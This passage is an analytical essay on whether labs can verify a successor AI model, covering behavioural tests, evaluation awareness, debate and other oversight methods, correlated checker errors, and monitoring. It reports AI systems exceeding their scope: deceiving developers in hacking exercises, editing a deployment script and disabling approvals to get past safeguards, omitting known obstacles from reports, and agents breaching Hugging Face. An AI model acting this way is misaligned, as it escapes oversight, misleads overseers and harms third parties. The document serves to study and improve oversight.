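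Another test suggests how carefully the director would have to word such a claim. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated. According to OpenAI, Astra went beyond its task in 60 of 499 cases when the instructions did not mention the internet. For instance, it wrote malicious contributions to other people's software and invented identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went beyond its task in 2 of 500 cases. OpenAI's planted answer and AISI's exercises both test whether a model stays within its scope when it is struggling with a hacking problem. Astra passed OpenAI's test every time, but failed 12% of AISI's exercises when the instructions did not mention the internet.

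Anthropic relies heavily on an automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores of any so far, and that it was much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits it had been given or take actions that are hard to reverse. But Anthropic also reports that in separate tests of the model as an agent, without the safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. These results are consistent, but "best-behaved model" summarises many tests, and a director who needs the model for one kind of work should look at the tests closest to that work.

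### Looking inside, and asking outsiders

Studying a model's internal activity could in principle support a stronger claim about its goals, because it examines how the model makes a choice as well as what it chooses. Anthropic now does some of this in its audits. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes the procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores various internal states from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the state to a concrete choice the model made.

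This is more informative than the model's own account of why it acted, but it only covers states that researchers know how to look for, in the transcripts they examine. If nobody can detect a preference for a good benchmark score over an honest report, the director can't treat the absence of a reading as evidence that the model lacks that preference.

Outside evaluators address a different weakness, that a company benefits from a favourable verdict on its own model. But they work under tight limits. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and could read its written reasoning for two of them. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its Opus 5.5 tests, although METR signed off on the final text. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. These arrangements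 may be reasonable ways to protect confidential information, but they leave readers less certain that the evaluators published everything they wanted to. Access may be improving. According to the newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company.

### From the evidence to a decision

Somebody at the company then has to weigh all this and decide whether to accept the model. OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass alignment tests before staff can use it internally, and that use is restricted at first. This is the right time to decide on a model that will do research, because if the laboratory tested only before public release, the model could already have spent months helping to build its own successor.

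Test results don't determine whether a new model should be accepted. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to its misbehaviour than Sol's, but released Astra anyway because the behavioural results made the company confident that it was more likely to respect restrictions. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests, but didn't consider them substantial evidence either way because the testing period was short and Astra often suspected it was being tested.

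Formal thresholds leave room for judgement too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for a later Anthropic model, describes Anthropic's risk assessments as "ultimately a function of vibes". It considers most of the resulting decisions good, but objects to the finding that Mythos 5.2 did not cross a threshold for speeding up AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and possibly up to three times, though that estimate concerned a somewhat different internal model. If the threshold is a doubling, an estimate this close to it still leaves the decision to whoever interprets the uncertainty.

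### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose the director puts the cheaper model through *n* independent tests and it passes every one. As with the random audits, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the model's true failure rate. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day.

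The figure of 300 failures a day is an upper bound. The true rate may be zero, and 10,000 clean tests are good evidence that it is low, but they can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 300 times a day at this scale. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the laboratory would need three million clean tests.

The same method works when a test does find failures, although the formula is slightly more complicated. The table applies it to results that OpenAI reports for Astra. In Apollo's test, the model helped with simulated research on the welfare of AI models and could falsify the data labels. For the coding tasks, OpenAI had Astra redo, in a simulation, the last step of real tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. An automated monitor then graded any misbehaviour. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would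 strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 means behaviour that is part of a broader harmful plan.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Cases | Failures | Failures per million at the observed rate | Failures per million at the 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, after an explanation of the harm | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| False labels, without the explanation | 10,000 | 17 | 1,700 | about 2,550 |
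| Coding tasks, severity 4 | 54,218 | 0 | 0 | about 55 |
| Coding tasks, severity 3 or above | 54,218 | 34 | about 630 | about 835 |

These results are impressive compared with those of earlier models. Sol received 73 flags of severity 3 or above on the same coding tasks, and it falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. But a laboratory that runs a million agent tasks a day should still expect several hundred serious incidents daily if its tasks resemble these. It could presumably recover from most of them, but it might not recover from a bad choice about training data that it noticed only after building two more models on the result.

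The calculation also works only if the tests are independent, and they often aren't. If the director's 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the model behaves much the same way every time a scenario is repeated, she has in effect run about 100 tests, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. All 20,000 clean runs in Apollo's test came from one simulated research task, so they are much stronger evidence about that task than about others.

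Two further assumptions are harder to check. The tests must resemble the model's actual use, and the model must behave the same way when someone is testing it.

OpenAI's coding simulation is a serious attempt to meet the requirement of resemblance, because it starts from work that employees really requested. When OpenAI showed another model a real record and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But OpenAI warns that internal coding work differs from what outside users do with the model. The director also has no past examples for testing a successor on its most consequential tasks, such as choosing training data for a model more capable than any that now exists.

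### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that its rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Rates in more recent models are often higher, but the figures come from different tests and don't form a single trend.

Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. In the coding simulation, which was designed to look real, OpenAI found such awareness in only 9.6% of cases for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. For Anthropic's models, cheema cites figures of 32% for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These are the shares of audit transcripts in which a judge connected internal signs of awareness to a choice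 the model made, which is a more specific measure than a passing remark. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra did.

Suppose the cheaper model passes 10,000 tests but recognises 50.6% of them as tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The director can set those aside and rely on the other 4,940. Her upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.03% to about 0.06%, or from 300 failures a day to about 600, which she can accept. OpenAI ran a similar check on its coding simulation by excluding every case in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer over all the cases, so openly suspecting a test does not explain Astra's improvement.

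The correction works only if the remaining tests are a fair sample, and they may not be. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and the tests most likely to provoke misbehaviour may also be the easiest to recognise. For example, a password left in plain view beside an impossible task looks more like a test than an ordinary request to fix a bug does. If the cheaper model recognised every test in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, the director could run ten million tests and learn nothing about how it would act in similar situations outside testing.

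A developer can learn a lot from clean test results about whether a new model is careless, but very little about whether it has a hidden goal. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw. If the flaw is carelessness that would make the model fail half of all tests, ten clean tests are enough to make the flaw very unlikely. If the flaw is instead a hidden goal, suppose the model would recognise what she was doing and pass the whole set 95% of the time, while a sound model would pass 99% of the time. A perfect result would then lower her estimate only from 10% to about 9.6%.

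Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's hacking exercises might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. If it attacked other people's software only because it had correctly concluded that the software didn't exist, the results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets. But OpenAI reports that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their scope. A model that treats tests as simulated may therefore later make the same assumption about a real environment. AISI was still running experiments to find out how much this suspicion affects Astra's actions.

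The most important thing to measure is how much the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, and in which direction. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this for Mythos 5.2, although it tried to measure how often the model was aware of being tested. The criticism seems fair, at least as it applies to the director's problem, because a model that noticed every test but never changed its behaviour would be perfectly testable. The goal is what cheema calls evaluation invariance, and a laboratory that reports only rates of awareness hasn't yet measured it.

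### Limiting a system that nobody can read

In the 2019 report, Drexler offered a reply to much of this. He argued that people can control a system without understanding its internal workings, because they can limit what it does from outside. They decide what information it receives, how much computing power and time it gets, and what task its output serves. For example, they don't need to read the weights of his translation system to know that it has never received the laboratory's passwords.

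This is a good argument for narrow systems, because access permissions and network connections are ordinary code that an engineer can read. Many of the services that worked on the cheaper model could run with limited permissions and network access. The program that ranks training documents, for example, needs the documents and a processor, but not an internet connection.

The argument is weaker for the cheaper model itself, because the laboratory wants it for so many purposes. It needs to read the laboratory's code and results to do research, so restricting its inputs would quickly make it less useful. It also needs enough computing power to train other models. Its tasks include writing code that people will run and choosing data that future models will learn from. The director can ensure that it stops after each task, but its choices continue to affect the systems built from them, and limits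 on the model's own actions do not cover those effects.

A general model may also be able to change its own bounds. OpenAI gives examples from the coding simulation in which Astra did more or less this:

- When a safeguard allowed production changes only from the main version of the code, Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception, then tried to use it.
- When an application refused to let it add test users, Astra used an administrative connection to put them directly into the database.
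- When a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, Astra gave the helper every available action across the connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions.

In each case the model seems to have been trying to do what the user had asked. The helper case is the most relevant to a pipeline of services, because one system was setting another's bounds. People who rely on bounds instead of trusting the model have to make sure that neither the model nor anything it configures can change those bounds.

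Instructions also help. AISI found that more explicit wording cut violations from 60 to 2. But an instruction works only if the model follows it, and whether it will is one of the things the director is trying to establish. Technical restrictions on the model's access give her a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on its disposition.

The laboratory could still set some useful bounds on a general successor. It could let the cheaper model write and debug experiments but not select training data, or could confine it to work whose results people can check directly. The director would then need to establish much less before she accepted the model, but she would be accepting it for fewer purposes than the laboratory had in mind, and someone else would have to select the data. Drexler's reply therefore gives her a way to narrow the decision, but not grounds for accepting the model as a replacement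 for the old one in all its uses, which is what she asked the services to build.

### Refusing a model

A laboratory that can neither verify a model nor restrict it tightly enough can still reject it. OpenAI appears to have done this in September 2026, when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, attributed the decision to internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

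This is evidence for the reply that people hold the goals. The company had a newer model, a planned date and intense commercial pressure. Its tests found an important kind of fault, and people acted on the result. Anyone who claims that human acceptance is already a formality has to explain why they didn't simply release the model.

But the case can't show how often developers accept a faulty model, because nobody would have shelved a model over a fault they hadn't detected. Developers were also looking for the kind of fault they found in GPT-6.1 Astra. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had strong reasons to test whether its models stayed within their scope, and it had built tests to check this. Shelving a public release is also a narrower step than refusing to use a model for research.

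By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in the company's own risk framework. This makes it the closest thing yet to the successor in the example. Mowshowitz recounts that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This closely resembles the cheaper model's lost tendency to admit mistakes, except that OpenAI had a test for the problem and saw the decline before release. Mowshowitz credits the company with openly reporting several of the model's problems, but the similar scores don't reassure him. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he sees a successor that only matches its predecessor's results as a sign of losing ground.

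## Using AI systems to check other AI systems

The research director cannot establish on her own that the cheaper model is fit to replace the old one, but she can ask other AI services to help. They could read every change to the code, search the discarded training data and question the new model in thousands of situations. Laboratories already use AI systems in this way, for instance to score the transcripts of a behavioural audit. Researchers call the more ambitious versions scalable oversight: methods that help people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

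A developer can verify a fault that an AI checker reports, but she has to trust the checker when it reports none. For example, the checker might report that the data filter removed 4,000 documents in which the old model admitted a mistake. She can open some of them and see for herself, even if the checker is untrustworthy. If it reports that it found nothing wrong, she has nothing to open, and she is relying on the checker's competence and honesty instead of those of the model it checked.

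Much of the research on scalable oversight tries to make a report of no faults stronger evidence that the work is sound. If a capable system had every incentive to find a fault and found none, that is some evidence that none exists.

### Why checking can be easier than doing the work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, distinguish tasks by how much help a person needs to supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling a photograph. They can't demonstrate a backflip for an oddly shaped robot, but they can recognise a good one. With harder tasks, a person may not notice a flaw in an answer but would understand it if someone pointed it out. For example, a novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a move by the superhuman program AlphaZero is good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero plays against it as well as it can until the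 game ends, the novice can see who won by counting the score.

The simplest method is critique, in which one system looks for faults in another's work and shows them to a person. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw, whereas GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. The other reviewers could presumably have understood the inserted flaw if shown it.

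Critique would help the director most by covering more of the changes to the code. Her engineers had time to read 500 of the 3,000 changes, but a critic could read them all. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones, the engineers would have about 150 false alarms to check, which they could manage. But it might still miss the data filter. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), even strong models had low detection rates on earlier error-detection benchmarks.

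In debate, the critic argues against an opposing AI system. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large pull request. One system writes the code, and the critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for one input. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic then disputes a step that relies on a library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the laboratory is running a different version. An engineer can look up the version in a minute and settle the dispute without having read the pull request.

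The third method, recursive task decomposition, divides a task into parts small enough for people to judge. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied it to whole books. A model summarises short passages, then summarises those summaries, and so on until one summary covers the book. Someone who has never read the book can still check the summary of a passage against the passage. But it remained an open question how many real tasks can be divided so neatly. A theme that runs faintly through every chapter could disappear from the final summary even though each step looked fine. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI safety research, where people could combine sound results in a flawed way and deploy a dangerous model. In the case of the cheaper model, one service might correctly show that the filter left every benchmark score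 unchanged, and another that the benchmarks were reliable, but the discarded documents could still have been important.

### What the theory of debate guarantees

In the original version of debate, two AI systems receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One wins exactly when the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

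Irving and colleagues support this with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. In place of the human judge, they put a program H that always runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If one system submits an answer *x* to a question *q* and the judge checks it, they can settle questions of the form

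∃*x* H(*q*, *x*): "there is an *x* that the judge accepts".

These make up the class NP, which includes factoring and other problems whose solutions are easy to check. An opponent who can reply with *y* extends this to

∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*): "there is an *x* that the judge accepts whatever the reply".

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play by the debaters gives the right answer.

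Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle such a large question. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, states how many primes there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion). She must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and her opponent Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it the same way. After 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does some subtraction and one primality test instead of a billion, and still catches a wrong total if Bob plays well.

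The theorem makes the strong assumptions that both systems play perfectly with unlimited computing power, that the judge never errs on the small question at the end, and that the debaters really oppose each other. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and leave it to experiments to find out whether people are good enough judges. In their own very simple experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the six pixels it saw, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when they chose four.

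They also point out that debate needs facts that someone can reveal. Two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever uncovers it. The director's question about how the cheaper model would behave next year is partly of this kind. A critic can help by naming a situation in which it expects the model to hide a mistake. Her staff can then run the model in that situation and see whether it does. This could uncover failures that nobody at the laboratory had thought to test for. But if the model recognises the test and behaves differently, the staff won't see the behaviour under debate.

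### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A debater with limited computing power can lose even when it knows it is right. Suppose *x* is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims *x* is itself prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor of *x*. Both debaters can quickly check that *x* is not prime, so they know one of her claims is false. To identify the false claim, Bob would have to find a factor, which is so hard that a common form of encryption depends on the difficulty. He has to guess, and he will probably pick a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it also arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing it.

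Their solution, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and divides the argument for it into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each subclaim is.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low. She says which, and divides that subclaim in turn.
4. In each round, Alice earns more the further out Bob's probability was, provided that she named the direction correctly. Until the last round, the game measures this against Bob's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

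Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so she gains almost nothing by hiding it.

The guarantee is that an honest prover can win if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. It also ensures that a dishonest prover cannot win on average against an estimator with somewhat more computing power, even if her argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that if both of the honest prover's conditions hold for nearly all questions, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly once neither side can gain much by changing its strategy.

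An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. More precisely, it is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a drug worked in two-thirds of its studies, and the conclusion is that it worked in most of them. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to change this conclusion, so ρ is 4. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects this definition because an error in the earlier version undermined the main theorem.

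The restriction is sensible, since an argument that fails if one vague judgement is slightly wrong deserves little trust. But claims about safety often have this form. Suppose the services claim that none of 1,024 discarded documents mattered, and the debate halves the set ten times. A mistake about either half can make the conclusion wrong, so ρ is 2 at each step. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of times the argument is divided. Here that is 1/2,048, while the reward in the last round can be as high as 1. The estimator's advantage from any remaining errors must be even smaller than 1/2,048 for the reward to separate honest provers from dishonest ones. The theoretical limit on the estimator's computing effort also includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, this factor is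 about a billion, so the method needs arguments that divide into only a few parts at a time.

If the director used this protocol, it would tend to reject a good model that nobody could defend with a stable argument rather than accept a bad one. This is the right way to err, although a laboratory in a hurry may disagree. The requirement that the prover can answer every subclaim would be harder to meet, because no service can yet reliably predict what another large model will do in every situation.

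### How well checking has worked so far

The experimental results are much less impressive than the theorems. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that in early tests on reading comprehension, debate often made judges no more accurate than simpler methods did. It proposes that the systems instead cooperate to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check.

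*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, so that prior knowledge would not count as a benefit of debating. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.61% correct, but were still wrong on more than two questions in five. Their accuracy on related topics rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, which was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). When weaker AI models served as judges, the effects ranged from significant improvements to declines. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging, at least about using debate to grade a model's answers during training.

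Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how oversight changes as the system under supervision becomes more capable than its supervisor. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or catch a "Houdini". They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated D points below an opponent wins with probability

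1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

A player who is 400 points behind therefore wins one game in eleven. As a measure of general ability, they used each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They then fitted lines relating this rating to skill in each role and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
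|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden fault in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate can be right half the time by tossing a coin, so Debate's higher success rate overstates its advantage over the other games. The success rates fall further as the gap grows.

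These figures are projections from the fitted lines and may be too pessimistic in places. In the backdoor games the models played, even the strongest Houdinis did not do much better than 50% against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but no better at hiding it. But the researchers had only instructed the models to deceive, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. A model that had learned to deceive during training might do it better.

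The paper also considers whether a laboratory could cross a large gap in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the final Houdini is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability. If Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are equally good at the game, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two 200-point steps succeed 6% of the time. If Guards instead have a 600-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability, one step succeeds 76% of the time, two steps 83% and four steps 80%. Intermediate models therefore help only when checking is substantially easier than deceiving the checker, and even then using too many can lower the chance of success.

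According to Bodkin and colleagues, there is no documented case of a leading laboratory using such scalable oversight protocols in production. Laboratories use AI systems to check AI work every day, but without the structure the theorems require.

### Collusion and shared mistakes

If the director asks several AI systems to check the cheaper model, they might cover for it and for one another. Drexler argues that such collusion would be fragile. Systems can collude most easily when there are few of them, they have similar histories and objectives, they interact repeatedly and can see what the others do, and only a few are needed to make the deception work. A developer can arrange the opposite conditions, often for ordinary engineering reasons. Several different systems can propose answers for a varied set of critics to examine. Each system can be a fixed copy that has no memory of earlier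 cases and receives only the information its task requires. A conspiracy would then have to include every critic, because any one of them could expose it.

Drexler also considers superintelligent systems that guess that others like them exist and cooperate without communicating. He replies that systems this clever would also infer that some of the others were unlike them and had been set up to oppose them, and would conclude that deception was risky. This seems right if developers control what the systems know and whom they can contact. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that coordinated before the attack on Hugging Face show that using many systems is not enough to stop them from cooperating. But those agents had found a way to exchange messages and were working on similar tests, so the episode fits his conditions fairly well.

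However, checkers trained on similar text and tasks may all miss the same fault without colluding. Removing their memory or stopping them from communicating would not help, because the failure does not depend on coordination.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults. If they miss exactly the same faults, they both miss 10%, and the second checker makes the director more confident without catching any more faults.

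Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simple agreement would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. Their measure builds on an earlier one that subtracts this expected agreement:

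κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models in fact agree in this sense on 91% of questions, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Their own version also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident the models are.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better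 on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right compared with 41%. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlations and that their similarity measure uses only multiple-choice questions. The results are still a good reason not to rely on the old model, or a closely related one, to check the cheaper one.

Later studies mostly had similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard in that analysis, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using a checker from another company may not solve the problem, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated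 as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with another kind of AI judge and also found correlated errors, including with each company's more expensive models.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) studied three leading models that checked whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for programming. If this means the share of a pair's errors that both models made, it is possible to work out what such an overlap would do for the director's two checkers:

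| How the checkers' errors are related | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1% |
| 16.1% overlap | about 2.8% |
| 20.6% overlap | about 3.4% |
| Identical | 10% |

A second checker with this much overlap would be well worth having, although it would miss about three times as much as an independent one would. These results contradict the others less than they seem to, because two models may usually fail on different questions and still choose the same wrong answer when both fail.

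Adding checkers helps less if there are some faults that none of them can detect. Suppose each checker misses 10% of faults, including 2% that every checker misses, and that the checkers miss the other 8% independently. Two checkers together then miss about 2.7% of faults. Five miss almost exactly 2%, and adding more cannot bring the rate below that.

How the director combines the critics' verdicts also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the same questions to 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option, so the vote discarded correct answers that only a few models had found. Critique and debate could keep those answers, because a single critic can point out the clause that the others misread,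 which a person can then check. The director should therefore look into every flag instead of counting votes. This would give her engineers more to check. Five independent critics that each wrongly flag 5% of sound changes would together send them about 680 of the 3,000 changes, compared with 150 for one critic.

### Ten generations of checkers

If the director accepts the cheaper model, the laboratory will probably use it to help check the next one, and that model to help check the one after. Suppose that a harmful change arises in 10% of generations and that 2% of such changes slip past the checkers. The chance of an undetected harmful change is then 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% in each generation. Over ten generations it is

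1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰ ≈ 2%.

Now suppose that the share that slips through grows by half each generation, from 2% to 3%, 4.5% and so on. By the tenth generation it is 77%. The risk over all ten is about 21%:

| Generations so far | Risk if the checkers always miss 2% | Risk if the miss rate grows by half each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 9.5% |
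| 10 | 2.0% | 21% |

All these inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real values. The calculation also assumes that the generations are independent and that nobody discovers a missed fault later. It does show how little can be learned from the first few generations. After three generations, the two risks differ by only about a third of a percentage point, and the laboratory would have the same clean record in nearly every case. More than half of the final risk comes from the last two generations.

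The miss rate could grow for several reasons. If more capable models make more similar mistakes, each checker will tend to miss more of the next model's mistakes. A harmful change that a checker misses might also make the model a worse checker, for instance by making it less likely to report mistakes. Finally, a laboratory might develop a model with a new ability before it has a good checker for that ability.

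The miss rate could also fall. In three of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied, greater general ability improved Guards more than Houdinis. If the miss rate fell by a third each generation instead of growing by half, the risk over ten generations would be only about 0.6%. A better checker might also find a fault that earlier ones had missed, while the laboratory could still repair it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for comparisons over time to find out whether review and control stay effective with each successor.

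A laboratory could get some of this evidence from a reference test. People would write, say, 500 pieces of work with known faults, mix them with sound work, and keep the set out of reach of every model the pipeline produces. Each new generation of checkers would take the same test. If the checkers miss 2% of faults, they should overlook about 10 of the 500. At 3%, they would overlook about 15, which checkers with a 2% miss rate could easily do by chance. At 4.5%, they would overlook 22 or 23, and the chance of a result that bad would be less than 1 in 1,000 if the true rate were still 2%. In the example of the growing miss rate, the test would probably reveal the problem in the third generation, when the total risk is still below 1%.

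The test works because people supply the answers, which keeps the standard from drifting along with the models. But people also plant the faults, so the test can include only kinds they understand. For example, if the 500 included several training sets without any examples of admitted mistakes, the test would show whether the checkers notice this kind of loss. Checkers might also recognise planted faults and look harder for them than they do in ordinary work.

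A fixed test also gets easier as models improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes the experiments on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, notes that developers have to choose new benchmarks for more capable models. The laboratory could keep the original 500 items for comparison and have people add harder ones each year. Having the current model write them would be quicker, but the test would then contain only faults that this model could think of, which it probably already knows how to catch.

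## Monitoring and stopping the research

If tests and AI checkers miss a fault in the cheaper model, the research director can still watch what the model does and stop it. Drexler relies on this when he argues that people can monitor fast research from outside the loop. For monitoring to protect the laboratory's goals, someone has to notice the problem, notice it in time, understand what it means, and act despite the drawbacks. The incidents of 2026 provide evidence on all four conditions.

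### Eight weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published a detailed timeline of the July attack on Hugging Face, in a technical report and in a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents' unauthorised activity began about two months before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI observed an agent doing both |
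| 27 June | Misused an internal service during a hacking test | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service, which they had already taken over | Staff took it offline, made repairs and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Regained internet access | Nobody intervened |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July |
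| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | Staff investigated an alert, began stopping the tests and made the connection with Hugging Face |

OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers a week after the attack had ended. Hugging Face had already noticed the breach, and on 17 July OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that led to the discovery concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, so staff might have taken longer to identify them without that activity.

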